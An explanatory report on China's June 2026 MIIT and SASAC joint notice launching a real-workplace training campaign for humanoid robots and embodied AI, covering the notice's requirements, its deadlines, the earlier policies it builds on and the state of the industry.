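# China's June 2026 plan to put humanoid robots to work in industry

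## What are humanoid robots and embodied AI, and who are the two agencies?

In June 2026 two Chinese central government agencies started a campaign to put humanoid robots to work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and other real workplaces by the end of the year. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes industrial policy. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the large companies that the central government owns. The agencies sent a joint notice to those companies and to the industry departments of ten provinces and municipalities. MIIT's official news account, 工信微报, published the full text on 9 June in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). Trivium China's *MIIT launches Bring Your Robot to Work program* (2026) dates the launch to 8 June, while Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026*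 (2026) dates it to 9 June. The agencies want robots to train at real workstations and then remain in regular use there. Tian, in the South China Morning Post's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*, described this as a move from dance performances and marathon races into such workplaces.

### Humanoid robots and the robots already in factories

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body and arms, but not necessarily legs. The planning form that accompanies the notice, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, lists legged, wheeled and other types under humanoid robots. A wheeled base can't climb stairs, but it doesn't fall over, and most factory floors are flat. The form also has entries for four-legged robots and for machines that only resemble humanoid or four-legged robots, so the campaign is somewhat wider than its name suggests.

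Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over the last five years than those in all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Most of these robots are fixed machines with a single purpose, such as assembly, inspection or sorting. Manufacturers produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids.

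A fixed robot arm works well because engineers arrange the production line so that parts arrive in the same position every time and the arm can repeat the same motion. That arrangement costs money, and it pays off when the product stays the same for a long run. In the planning form's worked example, a worker at the end of a battery-pack line plugs in and unplugs test leads that carry several hundred volts, at some risk from electrical arcing. But the line makes many variants in small batches, which makes conventional automation difficult. A robot that could recognise each connector and adjust its grip could take over the workstation with few changes to it.

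Much of the case for humanoids in industry rests on jobs like this one, which people still do because nobody could automate them cheaply. But plugging in a test lead takes a steady hand and a good camera but no legs, so a pair of arms on a cart might work as well as a humanoid.

### Embodied AI, the "brain" and the "cerebellum"

Embodied AI, also called embodied intelligence (具身智能) in Chinese policy, is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. The campaign covers both humanoid robots and embodied AI, which don't always occur together. A four-legged robot that finds its own way around a substation has embodied AI, for example, but a humanoid that plays back a recorded dance has hardly any.

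On most accounts, a lack of data is holding embodied AI back. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, considers the shortage of high-quality real-world data the main constraint in its 2026 report *具身智能训练场研究报告*. It argues that language models could learn from centuries of writing and the internet, but nobody had systematically collected, processed and stored a similar record of physical work. MERICS adds that a robot needs several kinds of data at once (images, language, touch and spatial position), and that developers can't easily share their data because neither hardware nor software follows common standards.

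Chinese engineers and officials commonly divide a robot's control software into a "brain" (大脑) and a "cerebellum" (小脑), named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. The "brain" interprets the scene and plans what to do, and the "cerebellum" turns the plan into motion and keeps the robot balanced. MIIT and SASAC combine the two words in their notice and want both systems to cope better with disturbances and changing conditions. Beijing's science and technology commission lists them as separate tasks in its explanatory note to a draft city plan, *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*. One task is to develop a large model for the "brain", and another is to build a library of skills for the "cerebellum".

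In the battery example, the "brain" identifies the type of connector and checks whether a port is free. The sample entry on the form sets its accuracy at 98 per cent or better. The "cerebellum" brings the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree of the right position. The robot has 15 seconds for each operation, so it must plan quickly enough to finish in that time.

This division is made for convenience, and some newer systems blur it. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, interprets them with a language model, and produces the robot's movements directly. MERICS credits Google DeepMind with the first such model, RT-2. The Chinese company Galbot has three narrower models for its G1 robot, covering grasping, navigation and shop work. MERICS sees their narrow scope as a sign of how hard it is to build one model that does everything.

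### Why dancing is easier than plugging in a cable

Robots that can dance and kickbox may still have trouble with a cable. In a dance routine, the designers know every movement beforehand, the stage is flat, and the robot doesn't have to pick anything up. It must keep its balance while it follows the sequence, which is mostly a problem for the "cerebellum". Developers can rehearse such movements in simulation, as the robot maker Unitree does with Nvidia's software. MERICS calls these demonstrations misleading because the robots seldom act on their own in real time, and either follow a program or are controlled by a human operator.

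Running a race demands more, though less than it seems. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that the humanoid half-marathon of April 2026 would have barriers or planted strips between the robots and the human runners, and a category for remote-controlled robots. Entrants in the autonomous category had to find their own way, but along a road that the organisers had chosen months earlier.

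Handling objects differs from dancing because the robot must also respond to the object. A cable bends when the robot touches it, and a part may lie at an angle or slip in the grip, so the robot has to notice and correct for this. A dancing robot can carry on after placing a foot slightly wrong, but a robot that misses the socket when inserting a plug has failed at the task. If a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole job without an error only about 90 per cent of the time. MERICS lists cable assembly and the insertion of small parts among the tasks that Chinese humanoids struggle with.

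MIIT's own officials draw the same contrast. The ministry's science and technology department wrote of a shift from "kung fu mode" to "work mode" in 中国电子报's *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), an official explanation of the campaign. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) likewise contrasts running, jumping and dancing in controlled settings with the unpredictable tasks of everyday life. Xinhua is the state news agency and usually upbeat about the industry, which makes its admission that such tasks remain a fundamental challenge more credible.

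### The industry in mid-2026

China had more than 140 humanoid robot makers in 2025, and they had released more than 330 models, according to 经济参考报's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026), an article in a Xinhua newspaper. MERICS cites a government count of around 150 companies. 环球网's *补上具身智能发展短板*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, calls 2025 the industry's first year of mass production. That description is generous, because even the higher shipment count in 经济参考报, about 17,000, averages roughly fifty machines per model.

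The companies take different approaches. Unitree competes on cheap hardware. UBTech is testing its Walker robots in electric-vehicle factories, where they inspect parts and sort materials. AgiBot has built facilities where robots do tasks only to produce training data. Carmakers are also building humanoids, including XPeng, whose Iron robot navigates with algorithms from the company's self-driving work. Batteries, sensors and motors from the electric-vehicle supply chain give all of them a cost advantage. They still depend on some foreign suppliers, especially Nvidia for chips and development software, and German and Japanese firms for the precision screws that position joints.

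经济参考报 quotes analysts at the brokerage Haitong International, who think the main obstacle to commercial growth has shifted from robots' mechanical performance to how well they understand their surroundings, make decisions on their own and handle new situations. If the analysts are right, another hundred robot models will not help much. Makers need working sites where their robots can practise, but a private factory owner has little reason to let a slow robot learn on a busy production line.

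### What MIIT and SASAC control

MIIT influences the companies that make the robots. In its *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, MIIT lists among its functions drawing up industrial plans and policies, setting technical standards, coordinating the equipment-manufacturing industry and organising major national technology projects. It has also set up a standardisation committee for humanoid robots. Most of the well-known robot makers are private, so MIIT influences them through standards, projects and official favour.

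SASAC acts as investor on the state's behalf under its *Interim Regulations on Supervision and Management* (2003), which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued. It can appoint and remove the heads of the companies it supervises, evaluate their performance, and reward or punish them based on the results. The regulations also require it to respect the companies' autonomy in running their business, so its formal role does not include telling a power company which machines to buy. In practice, this limit is not strict. SASAC shares supervision with the Communist Party's Central Organization Department, and Asia Society's *State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC)* describes SASAC's evaluation system as a heavy influence on what the companies do.

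These companies are the central state-owned enterprises, about a hundred groups outside the financial sector. They include the electricity network operator State Grid, the oil company Sinopec and the carmaker FAW. Their combined assets were 99.3 trillion yuan at the end of August 2026, according to a SASAC official's briefing reported in *前8个月中央企业实现利润总额1.8万亿元* (戴 and 赵, 2026). The state broadcaster's report *央企资产总额突破95万亿元* (央视新闻, 2026) puts their purchases at more than 15 trillion yuan a year and says they account for about 80 per cent of China's crude oil output and 60 per cent of its electricity supply.

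Nearly all of that money goes on things other than robots. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so ten thousand of them, the scale the agencies have in mind, would cost 3 to 5 billion yuan, or about 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of one year's purchases. The companies could easily afford the robots, but that doesn't mean the robots would be worth the money.

One agency has influence over the robot makers, and the other has influence over a group of very large potential customers, who also own the refineries, substations and assembly lines where robots could train. In *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, the research firm China Policy sees the campaign as an attempt to turn industrial demand into training infrastructure, which would address both the scarcity of operating data and the robots' unproven commercial value. Some of these potential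 customers are also involved in development. In February 2026, central state-owned enterprises formed an embodied-intelligence consortium with private companies, universities and research institutes under SASAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026).

### What a joint notice is

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries can make formal rules. A notice (通知) ranks below all of these. Government bodies routinely use notices to pass instructions down the hierarchy. The joint notice from MIIT and SASAC contains no penalties for provinces or companies that fall short.

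They also committed no central money. The provinces and central state-owned enterprises are to provide funding through special funds and awards, and each site's owner has to reach its own agreement with a robot maker. Participants that do well can expect preference in later policies, standards and projects. In a funded procurement order, by contrast, the government would name a buyer, a quantity and a budget, and a supplier would receive a contract.

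A "special action" (专项行动) is a campaign with one goal and a time limit. The central government sets tasks and dates, lower levels of government submit plans and then report results, and the central government publicises the best cases. MIIT runs others in much the same way. In July 2026, Chongqing's economic commission passed on a notice about "smart factories" from MIIT and five other departments (重庆市经济信息委, *重庆市经济和信息化委员会转发《工业和信息化部等六部门办公厅（综合司）关于开展2026年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知》的通知*, 2026). The commission told district officials to encourage local firms to apply by mid-August, and said it would screen the applications and send a selection to the ministry. Its one-page letter does not require any firm to apply.

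Caixin wrote that the robot notice mandates action by local governments and state-owned enterprises. That fairly describes the wording, which includes minimum numbers of scenarios and dates for reports. The notice relies on administrative pressure, which differs between the two groups. Provincial industry departments belong to their provincial governments, and MIIT can mainly offer them priority for future projects. Heads of central state-owned enterprises, however, received the notice from SASAC, which rates their performance. The text does not tie the robots to those ratings, but a manager would be unwise to assume that SASAC will ignore them.

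## What does the June 2026 notice require?

MIIT and SASAC make few firm demands in their notice. Each of the ten provinces and municipalities must choose at least 20 scenarios, and each participating central state-owned enterprise at least ten. A scenario is one defined task at one kind of site, such as plugging test leads into battery packs. Plans were due by 30 June 2026 and final reports by 30 November. Most of the remaining text describes how to turn a scenario into regular work for a robot, and the agencies leave much of that to the participants.

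### Signing and publication

Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) dates the launch to 3 June, while other sources give 8 or 9 June. Tian and Cheng's *Humanoid robots move onto fast track* (2026) gives 9 June, as Caixin does.

The notice became public on 9 June. The business news outlet 第一财经 reported it at 09:01 in *工信部、国务院国资委联合开展2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), and the news portal ifeng reprinted the full text from 工信微报 about an hour and a half later. Both wrote that the agencies had issued it "recently" (近日). Xinhua used a similar phrase and said its reporter had learned of the notice on the 9th, so the agencies almost certainly signed it some days earlier.

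The reprinted text has no signing date. Of the reported dates, 3 June is the most plausible, though its only source is a briefing from a firm that soon gave another date. A six-day gap between signing and publication would be normal. MIIT and other departments drew up a plan for AI in manufacturing on 25 December 2025, and it appeared on MIIT's website on 7 January 2026, according to the source note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). The 8 June date is harder to explain, but it may be the day the document first appeared online.

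The difference mattered a little to the officials who had to submit plans. They had just under four weeks to find sites, bring partners together and set technical targets if the notice reached them on 3 June, but only three weeks if they first read about it on 9 June.

The general offices of MIIT and SASAC issued the notice, according to 第一财经, which identifies the issuers more exactly than most outlets do. The document number, 工信厅联科函〔2026〕256号, fits this, since it begins with the abbreviation for MIIT's general office and classes the document as a letter (函). General offices handle a ministry's routine business, so the notice ranks somewhat below a plan that the two agencies issue in their own names.

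### Ten provinces and an unlisted group of companies

The agencies addressed the notice to the industry departments of three municipalities (Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai) and seven provinces (Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan). They don't explain the choice, but they probably picked places that already have national AI pilot zones, since they tell these governments to use them. The central government wants new uses of AI tried first in these zones. Other provinces and companies may submit plans on the same model. In its explanation of the campaign in 中国电子报, MIIT's science and technology department supports this for places with a good industrial base and many possible uses.

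Which companies have to take part is less clear, because the notice is addressed to "relevant central enterprises" (各有关中央企业) and does not list them. Trivium China wrote that every central state-owned firm must find at least ten scenarios. China Policy wrote that only participating firms must do so, which is closer to the Chinese text. The total depends heavily on which reading is right. The ten provinces and municipalities must together find at least 200 scenarios. Twenty companies would add another 200, while all of the roughly one hundred central state-owned enterprises would add about 1,000.

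Even 200 is well above the national goal of more than 100 "high-value" scenarios by the end of 2026. The agencies may expect many scenarios to fail, or they may intend to count only the best. They don't define "high-value", which should make it easy for them to declare the goal met. They also want robots to pass validation and enter routine deployment in an unspecified number of representative scenarios. The best-known figure, 10,000, refers in the Chinese text to a capacity for deployment on that scale, though Caixin reported it as the number of robots in commercial use.

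The notice lists nine kinds of setting: manufacturing, testing and analysis, repair and maintenance, warehousing and logistics, catering and retail, medical and elderly care, workplace safety, emergency rescue, and disaster prevention and mitigation. It does not list private homes, farms or building sites. The agencies also divide the work into three fields: industry, services and "special" work (特种), meaning jobs in hazardous or other exceptional conditions. A province must cover at least two of these fields, while a company chooses scenarios that suit its business. No field has a minimum share, so a province could comply with 19 factory scenarios and one restaurant scenario.

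The criteria for choosing a site also favour factories. The need must be clear, the working conditions well understood, the work highly standardised, and the use of a robot economically feasible. A workstation on a battery line can meet all four criteria. Emergency services will probably offer routine jobs such as patrols, because rescues in collapsed buildings can't meet them all. The demand for standardised work also conflicts somewhat with the usual argument for humanoids, which is that they can handle variation. It leaves a fairly narrow range of jobs, where the procedure is regular enough to write down but the product varies too much for an ordinary robot arm.

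The agencies added counting rules to the planning form, which is available on the Beijing municipal government's website, to stop participants from padding their lists. Sites that offer nearly the same task with the same technical requirements count as one scenario. Scenario names must be specific, and the form gives "industrial production-line training" as an example that is too vague. A province may also count suitable sites that its companies have set up in other provinces.

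The agencies also want variety across the whole campaign. They tell provinces and companies not to crowd into the same types of scenario, but they don't assign types to anyone. All the participants drew up their lists in the same few weeks, and a province had no obvious way of knowing what the others would choose. Some duplication seems likely, especially in car and electronics plants, where several robot makers are already running trials.

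### The six tasks

The core of the notice is a list of six tasks. According to MIIT's explanation, each addresses a weakness in the industry. The tasks roughly follow the order in which a scenario would develop, from finding a workplace to copying the result elsewhere.

The provinces and companies must organise training spaces, which are real workplaces where robots can be trained, tested and validated, because MIIT believes robots have too few real and varied places to train. A space can be as small as a single workstation, service point or emergency-response post. The site's owner adapts it with as few changes as possible and reuses existing equipment. This keeps the owner's costs down and makes the trial more informative, because a robot that needs a rebuilt production line loses much of its advantage over conventional automation.

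MIIT also says that robot makers and their potential customers coordinate poorly, and that companies working alone make little progress. For each scenario, the site's owner and a robot maker or service provider are to form an application consortium with suppliers and research institutes. The owner sets measurable deployment goals, specifies what the robot must perceive and do, supplies data on the work process and the surroundings, and helps evaluate the result. The robot maker adapts its machine to the job, including its ability to plan, work alongside people and run reliably. Suppliers improve components, and research institutes work on technical problems that many scenarios share.

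The agencies encourage, but don't require, each consortium to name a leader and sign an agreement on technical targets, the limits of the task, ownership of intellectual property and the division of any gains. This leniency is surprising because a carmaker that lets a robot company record its assembly line gives away details of how it builds cars, and that company may also work for its competitors. Without an agreement, a cautious factory manager would have good reason to offer only an unimportant part of the plant.

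The notice gives the most technical detail on developing practical skills, which MIIT describes as a move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode". Each consortium is to produce a skill package for a real job, along with models, motion-control software and data recorded from physical robots at work. The agencies want the data to include faults, sudden disturbances and unusual conditions as well as successful runs. They also ask for robots that can work for long periods under heavy load, and for safety functions such as collision detection and emergency stops.

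It is uncertain how much of this material will leave the consortium. MIIT justifies the campaign partly by saying that shared training spaces prevent duplicate construction, let companies reuse data and computing power, and make trial and error much cheaper. 经济参考报 and 科技日报's *2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动启动* (2026) use nearly the same wording, but both attribute it to an MIIT official, so they don't confirm it independently. The notice calls for "orderly" sharing of data, subject to security, privacy and trade secrets, and only encourages developers to release their models in a national open-source community. Consortium members could therefore keep nearly everything to themselves without breaking any rule. If they did, the robots would still improve, but the savings from pooling would be much smaller than MIIT suggests.

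The next step is validation, which is meant to close the gap between a successful trial and large-scale use. The site's owner, or an outside body acting for it, writes a test procedure and sets the standard for passing. The test should cover safety, reliability, the success rate in real work, the gain in efficiency and whether the robot makes economic sense. If the robot passes, the province or company promotes its regular use at that site, at similar sites and in related fields. China Policy translates the official slogan for this as "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field". Proven operating systems, simulation platforms and components are supposed to spread to other robot makers in the same way.

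These measures are sensible, but there is no common pass mark. The owner both sets the test and grades it, and may be under pressure to fill a quota. In the planning form's worked example, which sets a demanding target, at least 99 per cent of plugging operations must succeed and each may take no more than 15 seconds. A robot that just met that target would attempt 1,920 operations in eight hours and fail at about 19. Whether a factory could accept that depends on what happens after a failure. If the robot detects the failure and tries again, it loses a few seconds, but if a worker has to free a high-voltage plug, the line gains little. The example has no target for recovery from errors, and other participants can set lower success rates.

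Where the technology or the work changes quickly, the notice says provinces and companies should leave room to upgrade or withdraw the robots, and must have a system for warning of risks. The agencies also encourage leasing and payment by results, which would make it easier for a user to return a robot that performs poorly.

The task of strengthening supporting conditions is much less specific. It covers technical standards, an identity record for each robot, training for people who understand both robotics and a particular trade, finance from investors, lenders and insurers, and local rules to help the industry. MIIT describes the purpose in broad terms, as improving the industry's supporting capacity. For most of these items, the agencies name no responsible body and set no date. The closest thing to a specific assignment is that the provinces are to explore local rules and robot insurance.

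Finally, MIIT wants successful projects to be easier to copy. Participants should write guides to them that cover changes to the site, deployment and daily maintenance, and should record how they dealt with matters such as liability and data ownership. Each province may recommend up to ten outstanding projects and each company up to five. Both limits are half the minimum number of scenarios, so a province with the minimum of 20 could fill its list even if only ten went well.

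### From the June plans to the November reports

A plan is a form with one row for each scenario. The province or company enters the site's owner, the task, its technical requirements, the type of robot, the members of the consortium and the number of robots it intends to deploy. It also indicates whether it will repeat the scenario within one organisation, across an industry or in other industries. The worked example lists ten robots and a scenario that will be repeated within one organisation. Completed forms went to MIIT's science and technology department and SASAC's planning bureau.

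The notice lists the deployment targets under the heading "November 2026", so participants were in effect working to a date a month before the end of the year. That left five months between the deadline for plans and the final reports for a consortium to adapt the workplace, train the robot, test it and put it into regular use. Tian counted less than six months from the announcement, but a scenario that existed only on paper on 30 June had even less time. Consortia that had already begun work together had a considerable advantage, and the agencies ask for continued support for such projects.

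During those months each province and company was to keep a list of its scenarios and a record of their progress. Each also had to consult the responsible authorities about jobs that need special permits or fall under safety regulators. MIIT and SASAC promised to track the work, send experts to the sites and help remove obstacles. By 30 November participants had to submit a summary with figures on how the scenarios had performed. The two agencies would then evaluate the whole campaign and publicise good results through a selection of model AI cases.

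The notice does not require anyone to publish the plans, validation reports or final figures. The recommended projects and model cases are the most likely to become public, and they are chosen because they succeeded. Readers could learn from them what a robot can do at a well-chosen site, but not how many projects at other sites were abandoned.

The form has no column for cost, but Shanghai's economic and informatisation commission covers it in its own application template, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版*. The template repeats the notice's criteria for sites almost word for word, but the commission also asks applicants for the estimated total investment, the contributions of the lead company and its partners, the sources of the money, and the technical, market and management risks. Applicants must also describe the expected economic benefit and a plan for continuing after the project ends. This makes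 the application closer to an investment proposal than to a planning table and gives Shanghai a better basis for rejecting weak projects, though it must have added work for applicants with only a few weeks to prepare.

In its robot-industry plan for 2026 to 2028, *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）*, Tianjin aims to build at least 20 real-workplace training spaces and more than 100 demonstration scenarios by the end of 2028. Twenty is also the minimum in the notice, but Tianjin's deadline is two years after the campaign ends. The city may have selected all 20 sites by June and still expect to need until 2028 to get them working properly. That would be a more realistic timetable than the one MIIT and SASAC set.

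### Rewards and omissions

The agencies don't say what their promised preference in later policies, standards and projects will be worth. Influence over standards could be the most valuable part for a robot maker, because a company whose approach becomes the standard doesn't have to pay to redesign its products to suit someone else's. The other incentive is publicity, which MIIT and SASAC plan to give successful projects through events that match suppliers with industrial customers and through an existing industry group for embodied AI.

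The notice leaves funding to the provinces and companies without specifying amounts. The lack of penalties probably makes honest failures easier to admit, but officials who want a share of future projects still have a reason to overstate the results of a weak scenario.

The notice contains no purchase orders. A company can meet its quota with leased robots, and the company itself enters on the form how many machines it commits to. Trivium China presented the campaign as an example of the Chinese state's ability to create demand for new technology through government procurement. That overstates the notice's text, but it may prove to be a fair description of the effect, since large state-owned companies could well buy robots to meet SASAC's expectations.

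The results will be hard to judge because the agencies don't define routine deployment, for instance by hours worked per week or by how often a person may step in. A robot that works two hours a day with an engineer beside it might therefore count the same as one that works a full shift alone. The agencies also don't say whether a robot counts if a person controls it remotely.

The agencies also say nothing about the people who now do these jobs. In the form's worked example, the goal is a battery-testing station with no human worker. That would spare someone a dangerous job, but neither the notice nor the form requires the factory to retrain that worker, offer them another position or discuss the change with staff beforehand.

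## Which earlier policies does the notice build on?

Most of what the notice contains had already appeared in national policy. Central departments had been encouraging organisations to test AI in real settings since at least 2022, and a 2023 MIIT document on humanoid robots covered leasing, consortia and demonstration factories. In June 2026, MIIT and SASAC mainly added pressure to act. Under earlier documents, provinces and companies could largely decide how much to do and when.

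### "Robot+" and the 2023 humanoid opinions

Chinese AI policy covered scenarios before it covered humanoid robots. In July 2022 the Ministry of Science and Technology (2022) drew up guiding opinions on AI scenarios with MIIT and four other ministries. "Opinions" (意见) are a common type of Chinese policy document, in which the issuer sets out aims and usually leaves the details to lower levels of government.

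MIIT and 16 other departments released the "Robot+" plan on 19 January 2023. They aimed to double China's manufacturing robot density (the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers) between 2020 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023). They also wanted more than 200 model scenarios across ten priority areas, and more than 100 new technologies and solutions. MERICS gives 2030 as the date for doubling the density, but the Chinese text of the plan gives 2025.

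Factories could help meet the density target by installing ordinary welding arms, so the plan did little for humanoids in particular. Local governments were also slow to follow. Chongqing issued its own version, *重庆市“机器人+”应用行动计划（2024—2027年）* (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, 2024), in October 2024, 21 months after the national plan.

MIIT turned to humanoids in the autumn of 2023, when it issued its guiding opinions on humanoid innovation, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023). Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023) dates them to 20 October, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* to 2 November. MIIT probably signed them on 20 October and published them on 2 November, since Xinhua's English report appeared on 3 November.

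The ministry thought humanoids could become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles. By 2025 it wanted breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs, a secure supply of core components, and mass production of robots that met an advanced international standard. It also wanted demonstrations in hazardous work, manufacturing and public services. Its only numerical goals were two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027 the industry was to have a reliable supply chain, reach a large scale, and see its products "deeply integrated" into the real economy, in Xinhua's English wording (*China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025*, 2023).

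Much of the 2026 notice closely follows MIIT's 2023 opinions. The ministry already wanted demonstration production lines, especially in electronics and car plants, and consortia led by major companies. It also proposed "robots as a service", an open-source community, and regular lists of typical scenarios. It included farming and household work, which are not among the notice's nine settings. But it only encouraged regions and industries to open up sites, without naming any regions or saying how many sites there should be.

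### Embodied AI becomes a national priority

Each March the premier presents a government work report to the National People's Congress, setting out priorities for the year. The "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, first appeared in the 2024 report, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. Embodied AI first appeared in the 2025 report. *Chinese robots show skills* (gov.cn, 2025) lists it among the "industries of the future", alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, for which the government promised a mechanism to increase funding. The 2025 work report also included intelligent robots under AI+, with AI-enabled phones and connected cars.

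Ministries can use a mention in the work report as a basis for more specific programmes, although the mention itself brings no funding. Later in 2025, MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs cited both the report and the "Robot+" plan when they launched a pilot programme for eldercare robots.

The State Council turned AI+ into a full programme in August 2025, with opinions completed on 21 August and released on 26 August (State Council, 2025). The opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The main target is for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). MERICS counts robots among these terminals.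 The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the government did not explain how it would measure penetration. A phone with an AI assistant might well count, so China could reach 70 per cent with hardly any humanoids at work.

The State Council's General Office set the closest precedent for the notice's approach on 7 November 2025, when it published opinions on opening up application scenarios. The office defined scenarios as specific situations for testing new technologies, products and business models, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025). It chose five broad areas and 22 fields, and described a path from technical breakthrough to validation in a scenario, then to industrial use and system upgrades. MIIT and SASAC later applied the same sequence to robots, but defined scenarios more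 narrowly, which makes the scenarios countable.

Local governments had begun carrying out these opinions before the notice arrived. Beijing's May 2026 plan for opening up scenarios included humanoid robots and set a target of more than 100 city-level demonstration scenarios across all technologies by 2028. Shanghai's economic and informatisation commission had gone further with robots, calling on 7 April for entries to a catalogue of leading robot companies and scenarios in ten fields, from manufacturing to education. Participation was voluntary, and robot makers could enter only scenarios already in use and producing good results.

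MIIT also had its own programme for factories, the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions of December 2025, which include a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's translation. MIIT's science and technology department wrote in China Electronics News (中国电子报) that the robot campaign would be part of the ministry's broader work on AI in industry.

By the time of the notice, embodied AI was also in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. China Policy describes embodied AI as one of six top-priority future industries for the period. The plan's outline calls for large-scale demonstrations of new technologies, products and scenarios, as an MIIT official noted in 中国电子报 (2026) when explaining a hydrogen energy programme. Opening up workplaces had become a general method of Chinese industrial policy, and MIIT applied it to hydrogen three months before applying it to humanoids.

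### Did MIIT meet its 2025 goals?

MIIT met the goals that depended on building robots and companies but fell short on components and the "brain". Most of the goals are so vague that an official who wanted to could declare all of them met.

Mass production is the clearest success. According to MERICS, China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total. MERICS also cites a production target of more than 10,000 by 2025, which must come from another document because MIIT's opinions contain no output figure.

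China also has at least two humanoid companies with some claim to global influence. Unitree accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of global shipments of four-legged robots and operates in more than half of the world's countries and regions, according to 中国电子报's *制造老兵vs科技新锐* (2026). UBTech had revenue of about 2 billion yuan in 2025. But MIIT wanted "ecosystem" companies, meaning firms around which other businesses build their products, and sales figures don't show whether either company qualifies. Unitree's lead in four-legged robots is also only indirect evidence of its position in humanoids.

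The best-documented industrial cluster is Yizhuang, a development area in Beijing. It has more than 300 robotics-related companies and an industrial chain worth over 10 billion yuan, according to People's Daily's *Over 300 robotics companies cluster in Beijing's Yizhuang* (2026). That is a press release from the Communist Party's newspaper, and its count includes robotics companies of every kind. Still, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all have innovation and testing centres backed by MIIT and local governments, so two or three clusters seems a fair count.

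Robots also reached the demonstration stage in factories. Besides UBTech's trials in car plants, the appliance maker Midea put a robot called MIRO U to work in its washing-machine plant in Wuxi in 2025, though the robot has six arms and is humanoid only in a loose sense. MERICS describes most uses as small trials at a single point in a process, but MIIT had asked only for demonstrations. There is less evidence of robots being used in hazardous work and public services.

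The supply of core components is not secure. China has 63 per cent of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts, but MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90 per cent of the precision ball screws. UBTech, Unitree, AgiBot and others were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, Jetson Thor. The United States has not focused its export controls on the chips in such computers, but it could.

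Progress on the "cerebellum" is easy to see, since Unitree's H1 can do a backflip and move at up to 5 metres per second. The "brain" is less advanced. A Chinese ranking cited by MERICS gives American companies an A for computing and data processing, ahead of their Chinese competitors. MIIT's own science and technology department wrote in June 2026 that there were still shortcomings in models and algorithms, the robots' performance, their adaptation to particular jobs and the supply of real-robot data. The ministry had an incentive to present its earlier policy as a success, so this admission is probably the most reliable evidence that the technical goals for 2025 were only partly met.

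The goals for 2027 are much harder to meet. MIIT wants humanoids to be an important new source of economic growth by then. China's GDP was 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Government Work Report Highlights* (2026). At the average prices that MERICS gives, the humanoids produced that year were worth 3.8 to 6.4 billion yuan, or about 0.003 to 0.005 per cent of GDP. Even if production grew tenfold by 2027 and prices stayed the same, the share would be under 0.05 per cent.

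Deep integration into the economy also looks distant. On 30 November 2026, Xinhua's Korean service reported that most Chinese embodied AI models had less than 100,000 hours of training data, and that developers had not settled on a common technical approach. It added that shipping a robot was not the same as putting it to work. People in the industry expected the technology to converge and split again several times, with each cycle possibly longer than in self-driving cars. In *China’s embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*, Chi (2026) was more optimistic about progress in factories but still called the present a "validation period". If that is right, MIIT could meet its 2027 goals for output and variety of uses but miss the economic ones.

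### The February 2026 consortium

SASAC began organising its companies around embodied AI four months before the notice. On 10 February 2026 its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told a meeting on AI+ that central state-owned enterprises should be key providers of computing infrastructure and promote AI across the economy, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). Two days later Xinhua reported the formation of the embodied-intelligence consortium.

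Xinhua did not name any of the companies, universities and research institutes that belong to it. The consortium has five areas of work:

- finding strategic, high-value application scenarios
- building high-quality datasets
- developing key technologies along the whole industrial chain
- coordinating development across the wider industry
- linking industry with finance

These areas overlap heavily with the six tasks in the notice. A company that had started looking for suitable workplaces in February would have found it much easier to list ten by the end of June. It is unclear how many companies did so, because Xinhua's report covered the consortium's aims but not its results.

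The consortium is a single national body that covers a whole industry, whereas each application consortium that the notice calls for serves one scenario. SASAC may have hoped that the national body would help site owners and robot makers find each other.

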